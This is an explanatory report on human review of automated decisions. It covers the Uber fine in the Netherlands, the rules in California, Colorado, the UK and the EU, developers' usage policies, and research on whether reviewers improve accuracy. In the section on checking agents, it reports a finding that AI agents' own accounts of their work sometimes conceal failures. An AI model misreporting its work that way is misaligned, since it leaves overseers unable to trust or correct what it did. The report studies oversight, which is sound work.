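The Reuters reporter Sterling wrote in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that drivers were suspected of fraud such as taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Both suspicions can have innocent explanations, since a driver may leave the shortest route to avoid a closed road and a passenger may ask the driver to cancel. A person could often find this out in a few minutes by calling the driver. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first.

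Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never removed those drivers permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent removals over low ratings. It said only a few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber also says it ended the practices years ago and now has human review and a way to dispute a suspension. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

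These replies leave much of the AP's case unanswered. Uber disputes that software made the permanent removals, but its public answer on temporary suspensions is that they were short. That argument concerns whether the effect was significant, and it would be stronger for a suspension of an hour than for one of a week. The figure of 126 drivers also covers only one year of the period and one ground for deactivation, and it excludes everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud.

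Still, the fine is very large for the harm on record. If the 126 were the only victims, it would come to about €6.5 million each. European regulators set fines partly by a company's size. PPC Land, a trade news site, puts this one at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%. The AP has not published the number of drivers affected, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate.

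The appeal court may reduce or annul the Uber fine. As of October 2026, no court had given a final ruling on it. According to PPC Land, companies have overturned or are contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced. If the judges rule on the permanent removals, they will have to examine what Uber's reviewers did. A log that shows a person approving each removal would help Uber only if that person had the driver's account, or at least more information than the rating.

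### "Replace" and "materially influences"

California's rules also turn on what the reviewer does, but they spell it out. They cover "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning software that works on personal data and whose results "replace" or "substantially replace" a human decision. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must:

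1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output along with other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply from 1 January 2027 to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses may still automate these decisions, but they must assess the risks, notify people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out.

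An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the regulator dropped this after heavy criticism from business. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers public comments on the revised rules, records objections from both sides. Some businesses still found the rules so broad that they could cover decades-old office software. Other critics argued that a company could now escape the rules by adding the bare minimum of human involvement, and that employers had already done this to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They wanted an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources.

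The agency refused to add a separate time requirement, reasoning that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it. It also declined to exempt software that recruiters use to search applications for key terms. The rules would apply if an employer used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace a human decision.

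The critics have the stronger argument about time. A minimum time per case would be easy to check, because a company knows how many cases it gives each reviewer. A rule that requires the "necessary" time could lead to a dispute in every investigation, and the company will hold most of the evidence. The agency is right, though, that a fixed minimum would suit some decisions badly, because checking whether an applicant holds a driving licence takes seconds.

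Colorado's SB 26-189, which also applies from 1 January 2027, is broader. It covers output that "materially influences" a decision. On an ordinary reading of those words, the law may apply even when a person with full authority reads the whole file and thinks hard about it, if the output swayed the result. Companies therefore have much less reason to put a clerk at the end of the process to avoid the law. But the law can also cover careful use of AI as an aid. A lender whose loan officers look at a risk score and sometimes disagree with it may need to meet the same requirements as a lender with no loan officers.

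The UK has loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR have replaced Article 22. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This test is close to the EU's guidelines, but a company in the UK does not need to find one of the three exceptions that EU law requires. It can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, provided it informs people and lets them contest the decision and obtain human review, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. Mills & Reeve adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK, since the safeguards would still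 have applied.

### Who rejected the other 480 applicants?

Suppose the hiring software from the earlier example ranks 500 applicants for one job. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications, invites five people to interview, and rejects the other 480 applicants without reading their applications. The recruiter has the authority to read any application and was never told to follow the ranking.

Only the tool determined that a particular applicant came 21st rather than 19th. The employer could say that the recruiter decided about everyone by choosing to stop at 20, but the recruiter would have made that choice whoever had applied. The recruiter's authority to read the other 480 applications made no difference to those applicants, because the recruiter didn't use it.

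In the EU, the rejections of the 480 therefore look solely automated, and the regulation lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. The rejections of the 15 whom the recruiter read and turned down are probably human decisions. The employer would need an exception for the other 480. Consent is doubtful, since few applicants would feel free to refuse. The contract exception has some support in the guidelines, which accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without software. With 500, a recruiter who spent three minutes on each would finish in 25 hours. That is tedious but possible, so it would be hard to show that automated rejection was necessary.

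Under SCHUFA, if the employer bought the ranking from an outside company that scores the applicants itself, that company may be making automated decisions too, because the employer relies so heavily on the ranking. The company may then need its own exception.

The UK would classify the 480 rejections the same way, but the employer could continue the practice. It would have to tell applicants about the automated decision, let them respond and provide a human review on request. If 30 of the 480 asked for a review, the recruiter would need another hour and a half at the same speed. This takes much less time than reading every application, but it helps only the applicants who think to ask.

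In California, the recruiter has not reviewed or analysed anything about the 480, so the tool has replaced a human decision and the employer must comply with the rules. According to Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, however, an employer need not offer an opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and makes sure that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. In Colorado, the ranking plainly influenced the outcome, since nothing else did.

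So all four regimes would probably treat the 480 as cases the tool decided. They differ on a more careful employer whose recruiter reads all 500 applications with the rank shown beside each name.

| Regime | Recruiter reads only the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 500 with the ranks showing |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered for the 480 | Not covered if the reading is genuine, unless the ranking still settles nearly every outcome |
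| UK | Covered for the 480 | Not covered if the reading is meaningful |
| California | Covered for the 480 | Not covered if the recruiter analyses the applications and can depart from the ranking |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered if the ranking affects the choice |

An employer might try to avoid the EU, UK and Californian rules with little effort by having the recruiter glance at all 500 applications for ten seconds each, so that a human had looked at every file. This would take under an hour and a half. Ten seconds might be enough to spot a missing qualification, but probably not to weigh the ranking against an applicant's career, and a regulator with access to the software's logs would see how long each file was open.

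The previous section's proposal to let software make only the favourable decisions, such as releasing a defendant, works when a favourable decision for one person does not take a place from another. Here, if the tool can put only 20 of the 500 applicants in front of the recruiter, choosing them also rejects the other 480. An employer could instead have the tool advance 20 applicants and the recruiter read a shorter summary of each of the rest, but then it would be unclear whether the recruiter or whatever wrote the summaries had made the decision.

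### Limits in developers' own terms

Companies that supply AI models also restrict these uses through policies that their customers accept. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medicine, law, migration, law enforcement and essential government services.

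The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 is more specific about the reviewer. In fields like law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, a qualified professional must review the AI's advice or decision before it becomes final, and the organisation must disclose that it used AI. The policy names résumé screening and hiring tools. However, Anthropic applies these requirements only where the output reaches consumers and exempts dealings between businesses. An applicant never sees the employer's internal ranking, so it is unclear whether the requirements would protect the 480.

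Google's policy on generative AI, last revised in December 2024, prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields unless there is human supervision. Supervision requires less than review, because a manager can supervise a system from "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", by watching the overall rejection rate on a dashboard without reading any applications.

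On a natural reading, the 500-applicant tool breaks OpenAI's rule, because nobody reviewed the 480 rejections. Google's rule is easier to satisfy. None of the three companies explains in these policies how much reading or time counts as a review, a question that the CJEU and the Californian regulator considered.

The policies cover some cases that the laws do not, including countries with no rule on automated decisions and government agencies, which California's rules leave out. But they are contracts between the developer and its customer. The developer can close an account, but a rejected applicant has no claim under the policy and usually cannot tell which model the employer used. The developer sees the requests that reach its servers, but can rarely tell from them whether a recruiter later opened the file. If an employer runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer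 does not see even the requests.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land reports that the new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

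That sentence would matter most for the contract exception. At present, it counts against the employer with 500 applicants that someone could have read the applications in 25 hours. Under the proposal, the employer could answer that this alternative is irrelevant. PPC Land suggests that the Uber analysis would also have been different. Uber could have argued that blocking a suspected fraudster at once was necessary for its contracts, and the AP could no longer have replied simply that an employee might have checked first. The proposal would have less effect on the finding that Uber told drivers too little.

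The proposal had not become law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo described the existing Article 22 as the rule in force. The EU's ban, its three exceptions and the SCHUFA reading of "decision" therefore still apply.

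## What human reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

Some human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but anyone with the authority to correct a wrong recommendation can also overturn a right one, so a review can also add mistakes. Most rules on automated decisions assume that a person who properly reviews a machine's output will catch its mistakes.

### When a second look adds mistakes

Suppose a system gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct answers. The final share of wrong decisions is then:

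e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds.

A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors can still make its decisions less accurate overall. If the system gets 5% of 10,000 benefit decisions wrong, the reviewer fixes 250 of the 500 errors. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% adds 190 errors, and the error rate falls to 4.4%. Both reviewers leave at least 97% of the correct decisions unchanged and would probably seem careful to their managers.

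Review reduces errors only if w is less than c × e / (1 − e). The limit gets tighter as the system improves. For a reviewer who catches half the errors:

| System's error rate | Review helps only if the reviewer overturns fewer than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% of correct answers |
| 5% | 2.6% of correct answers |
| 1% | 0.5% of correct answers |

So a reviewer who improved the results of an old system may worsen those of its replacement without changing any habits.

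For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. In the example, 57% of the first reviewer's overrides would be right at w = 2%, and 47% at w = 3%.

This counts every mistake equally, which an agency may not want to do. If it thinks wrongly refusing a benefit is five times as bad as wrongly paying one, a reviewer who overturns many refusals could be worth having even if most of those overrides are wrong.

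The result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. In the earlier fraud example, 490 of the 650 people flagged were innocent, so if the agency treated every flag as a finding of fraud, it would be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose a reviewer clears 80% of the innocent people but also wrongly clears 20% of the fraudsters. That leaves 98 honest people accused and 32 frauds undetected, or 130 mistakes instead of 490. But if the same reviewer checked all 10,000 claims and wrongly overturned 20% of the correct answers, the review would introduce a large number of new errors.

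### People, machines and the two together

Researchers began measuring these effects with simple risk scores. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to predict the risk of releasing particular defendants before trial. Some participants also saw the prediction of a model trained on US Justice Department records. These participants still predicted less accurately than the model alone, and they judged both their own accuracy and the model's poorly. Seeing the model's prediction also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

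A risk score can change what people care about as well as what they predict. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made decisions in a simulated government loan programme. Participants became more cautious when they saw a risk score, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. Although the programme existed to help people, more accurate predictions of default made participants less willing to do so. Neither experiment used real judges or loan officers, who have more training but also more cases.

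*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers of consequential decisions do.

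The result depended mostly on who was better to begin with. If the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them. If the AI was better, the person dragged it down. Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
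| Identifying birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

People fixed 17 more mistakes than they introduced for every 100 birds, but introduced four more than they fixed for every 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If so, human review works best on the tasks where AI is weakest, and there will be fewer of those as AI improves.

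Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, mostly with new studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The studies varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular office, but the overall pattern was the same as with older AI.

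The relevant comparison depends on what an institution would do otherwise. If the law requires a person to decide, the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, and the AI usually helps. If the institution could let the AI decide alone, the evidence suggests that adding a reviewer will often reduce accuracy. A reviewer may still be worth adding for the reasons of responsibility and dignity described earlier. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and error rates don't measure either of them.

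### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Random overrides do harm. A judge who overturns recommendations at random overturns the same share of right and wrong ones, so c equals w. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 20% of cases and the judge overturns 10% at random. In every 100 cases, the judge fixes two errors and creates eight, which raises the error rate to 26%.

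The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. So some people know things about defendants that the algorithm misses, and a court that removed all discretion would lose what those judges add. A court could let only the good judges override the algorithm, but it would need years of outcomes to identify them, and it can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. As in the New York study, that gap complicated the comparison, and Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to handle it. A judge may also look mistaken on this measure after making a defensible choice, such as releasing a risky defendant who needs to care for a sick child.

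### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Defenders of human review often hope that reviewers will notice when a system treats one group worse than another. Three large studies of recruitment test this, and their results differ on how closely people follow the machine's recommendations.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment at the University of Washington in which 528 people shortlisted candidates for 16 occupations. Each time, they had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Names and membership of student and community groups indicated each candidate's race.

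With no advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, participants chose mostly white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates about 91% of the time. When the bias was milder, modelled on that of real language models, participants copied it almost exactly. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices a long way towards them.

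The study's design probably exaggerates how much people defer to a machine's recommendation. The four real candidates were about equally good and participants had to choose three, so they could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing worse candidates. But ties are common in recruitment, and an employer that breaks them by race is discriminating even if everyone it hires is qualified.

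Professionals behaved differently in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

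One group of professionals had no AI, a second had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

These professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the model every time. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of excessive trust.

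Even this weak influence changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men, despite the warning. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, so their review did not filter out the bad advice.

The two experiments' results, 90% and 55%, are more consistent than they look because the conditions differed. The American participants had nearly identical candidates and little other information, while the Europeans could see differences in age, education, income and interview scores, and had already stated their own preferences. People seem to rely on a recommendation most when they have no strong view of their own.

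Real recruiters provide the most encouraging evidence. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy the software listed 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, and then searched the CV database by hand. The researchers compared the rate at which women were selected with the rate for men, so that 1 means equal rates:

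| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who looked at the list contacted a more balanced set of candidates from it than the software had put at the top. The candidates they contacted from their later searches were more balanced still. The recruiters probably weren't balancing deliberately, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, though a full CV can give clues.

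However, recruiters chose which lists to check, so the mix of jobs could explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The software's top recommendations scored 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the skipped jobs. The skipped jobs therefore probably led to fewer women regardless of who chose the candidates. The evidence that recruiters corrected part of the software's imbalance is stronger because it compares the software and the recruiters on the same jobs.

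### Why reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is the usual explanation for failed reviews, but several causes can produce the same behaviour.

People who see a number or an answer first tend to adjust too little from it, an effect called anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on oversight, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An official who sees "high risk" at the top of a file may read the rest looking for signs of risk.

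Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for an object. They missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the pictures, and 30% of the time when it was in one picture in 100. A benefits officer who checks 50 files a day from a system with a 1% error rate would see one error every two days on average. So as a system improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors, even though the formula requires them to be more careful.

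Heavy workloads make this worse. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Nevada's referees may have only half an hour for a long ruling. Agreeing with a recommendation is quicker than overriding it, because an official who overrides one usually has to find a reason and often has to write it down.

Over months, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, and so are less able to take over when a machine fails. A referee who stops writing rulings may eventually find it harder to spot errors in them.

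Few experiments last long enough to detect such a change. The University of Washington participants, for instance, spent about 25 minutes on the whole study. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Practice can help too. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters chose after seeing the list became more balanced over the 27 months, perhaps because recruiters learned the software's weaknesses.

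Finally, reviewers may follow the machine because they fear blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can defend the decision more easily if the algorithm recommended release than if it recommended detention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. Albright argues that this is consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

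*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who committed misconduct changed little. The judges had the same information before and after the election, so the change probably came from the risk to their careers.

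Training might help someone who trusts the machine too much, but it will do little for an official who doubts the recommendation and follows it because that is safer for them. That official needs a manager who will defend a reasonable override even if it turns out badly. Otherwise, an official in the "moral crumple zone", who is blamed for failures they could hardly prevent, has good reason to agree with the machine.

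### Checking written drafts and agents

Reviewing a language model's work is different from reviewing a score. An official can compare a score, which is a single number, with their own estimate. A model's draft ruling already contains the facts, the law and the reasons, and it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a model which predicts reoffending has a known error rate because its developers defined a correct answer before they built it. There is no equivalent standard for a summary of witness statements, and its fluent text tends to persuade the police officer who checks it. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is better evidence that it is safe.

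There are good reasons to expect human review to get harder, but they don't show how much harder. *AutoAnalysis* found that generative AI improved people's performance by about as much as older AI had, which is some evidence against a collapse in review. But many of the tasks in that average have nothing to do with liberty or income, and reaching a good answer with AI's help is a different skill from spotting a bad one.

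AI agents carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, and many ask the user's permission before taking certain actions. There can be too many of these requests to check properly. Suppose a caseworker handles 30 files a day and an agent asks for eight approvals on each. At a minute each, the 240 approvals would take four hours. At five seconds each, they would take 20 minutes, but the caseworker would hardly be checking anything. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

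People who review an AI agent's work also depend on the agent's own account of it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, though agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. They also warn that, because developers often train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach later models that the actions were acceptable.

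If people cannot check every step, an agent can ask for approval only before the few steps that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment or sending a refusal. In this example, an agent that drafts letters freely but needs permission to send one would ask once per file, and the caseworker could spend eight minutes on each approval in the same four hours.

### Which remedies have evidence

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the output. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients for lower-carbohydrate meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested three ways of making people think first, including asking for an answer before showing the AI's. Participants in these groups copied fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw its suggestion with an explanation, but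 they liked these designs least, which may be why few products use them.

Hiding the score, as the DWP does, also prevents anchoring, but staff lose any useful information it contained. Having reviewers judge each case before they see the score keeps that information but takes more time, because they have to work out every case from the beginning.

Planting errors has less direct evidence behind it, but it also lets an agency measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A benefits agency could similarly add 100 deliberately wrong recommendations to its reviewers' queues each month and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 40, the agency would know that c is about 40%, give or take ten percentage points. It could estimate w by having a senior colleague re-examine a sample of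 overrides, then use the formula to check whether review is helping. Wolfe's results suggest that making errors more common should also keep reviewers more alert, but this is largely untested with officials who review AI recommendations.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. When recruiters at Jobindex searched by hand, women's relative rate was 0.69 among the candidates they looked at and 0.81 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention explains the improvement, which is plausible, but they did not test lower caseloads. The minimum time per file that California's critics wanted would rule out ten-second reviews, but it would not ensure that a tired reviewer thought about the file.

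Publishing override rates alone may do harm, because a rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. The finding on elections also suggests that public attention can push officials towards the recommendation that is safest for them. An agency would do better to publish how often its overrides turned out to be right. This is possible for appeals and missed court dates but much harder for rejected job applicants, whose later performance the employer never sees.

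Some popular remedies have mixed results:

- **Explanations.** In the 2024 meta-analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people given explanations gained more from AI, but the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways.
- **Dividing the work.** Giving people and AI different parts of a task went with better results in 2026. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance.
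- **Bias training.** When participants in the University of Washington study took a test of their unconscious racial associations first, they chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. The individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

A reviewer cannot be expected to see every problem from a single file. If a system refuses 8% of men and 12% of equally qualified women, each refusal may look reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight. One person might check individual decisions as they happen, while others monitor results over weeks and can retrain the system or change how the office works. The Joint Research Centre's results support this approach, because using a fair model did more to reduce gender bias than letting professionals overrule a discriminatory one.

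### What the law asks of reviewers

Governments mostly require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm.

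Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment. This puts the burden on the agency rather than the clerk. The process would be slow, and a strict version could block systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they would help, since few agencies have had to prove that their existing staff decide well.

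Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed than most of these policies. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults,
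- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

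The experiments suggest that the requirement on automation bias is weak. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and it still did. A provider could probably meet most of the requirement with a warning in the manual, which would not help the applicants.

It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer had deferred too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so a reviewer must look for unfairness as well as wrong predictions. To show that automation bias distorted a decision, someone must know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. A later scan may settle whether a doctor was right to accept an AI's diagnosis, but no such test can settle whether a shortlist was fair, and the company that built the software may define fairness differently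 from the employer that uses it. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. An employer's records of planted errors would give the expert firmer evidence, but Article 14 does not require employers to keep them.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, where protection depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, regardless of whether that person improved it.

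## Choosing which cases need a person, with examples from medicine

A benefits officer who spends ten minutes on each file can read about 40 a day. An agency that handles 100,000 claims a month would need around 120 officers to read them all. If it has only 12, they can either skim every file or read one in ten properly. Most institutions let software decide some cases, so someone has to choose which cases go to a person.

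### What a review is worth

The usual rule is to refer a case to a person when the chance that the system is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of a review. If a wrongful refusal does £1,000 of harm and a review costs £20, an agency should refer any refusal with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that no other way of dividing cases between software and reviewers costs less, if the estimated chances of error are accurate and the cost of a review includes the reviewer's own mistakes.

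The cut-off for human review depends on which mistake the system might be making. If wrongly paying a claim costs £100, a £20 review of an approval is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 20%. If wrongly refusing a claim does much more harm, the same system may need a person to check a refusal it is 95% sure of, but not an approval it is 85% sure of.

Reviewers make mistakes too, which raises the cut-off for sending a case to a person. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's wrong refusals and overturns 2% of its right ones, and each new mistake also costs £1,000. A review then pays for itself only when the chance of error is above about 7.7%. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the general rule that a case should be referred when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. Under this rule, a model should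 keep a case it handles badly if a person would do just as badly.

Suppose 3,000 refusals a month pass the cut-off and staff can read only 1,000. They should read the 1,000 with the largest expected saving, which may not be those most likely to be wrong. A 5% chance of wrongly refusing someone £2,000 should take priority over an 8% chance of wrongly refusing someone £500. If staff work in this order, the expected saving falls with each review, so the agency should hire another reviewer if the last case reviewed still has an expected saving well over £20.

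The downside of a review also grows with the number of cases waiting, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this effect in its model of referral. If files arrive at random and a reviewer can finish 30 a day on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait, including the review, of a sixth of a day when 24 files arrive daily and a full day when 29 arrive. Those five extra referrals a day make the average wait six times as long, so someone waiting for rent money or an operation may be worse off under a more cautious rule that refers more cases.

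Handing the whole case over can also waste information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model reads a patient's vital signs, and a doctor can learn the patient's history by talking to them. If either decides alone, the other's information goes unused. It can be better for the doctor to collect the history and enter it into a model that weighs both. In HMRC's travel-data scheme, the equivalent would have been a phone call to ask whether the claimant had boarded the flight.

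### When the numbers are wrong

The rule relies on the system's estimate of its own errors. Suppose a model rates 5,000 of its refusals as having a 1% chance of being wrong. Under the rule, no one reviews them, because a review would cost £100,000 and prevent 50 mistakes costing £50,000 in total. If the true rate is 5%, the agency has wrongly refused 250 people at a cost of £250,000, and it cannot tell this from its own figures.

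The agency learns whether a decision was right only when somebody reviews it, so mistakes stay hidden in cases where the model is confident and nobody checks. The simplest fix is to review a random sample of these cases. Reviewing 300 of those 5,000 refusals would cost £6,000 and should turn up about three mistakes if the model's estimated error rate of 1% is right, or about 15 if the true rate is 5%. But this would not reveal that a model was predicting the wrong thing, as when a US care-management algorithm predicted patients' costs and hospitals treated the result as a measure of illness.

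The rule is harder to apply when a mistake could kill someone. Governments do put a figure on lives; the US Department of Transportation, for example, uses a value of over $13 million per life saved to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. With that figure and a $200 review, the agency should refer any case in which the chance of a fatal error exceeds about one in 65,000. A developer would need nearly 200,000 test cases without a fatal error to show that a system was that safe, so in practice every case would go to a person.

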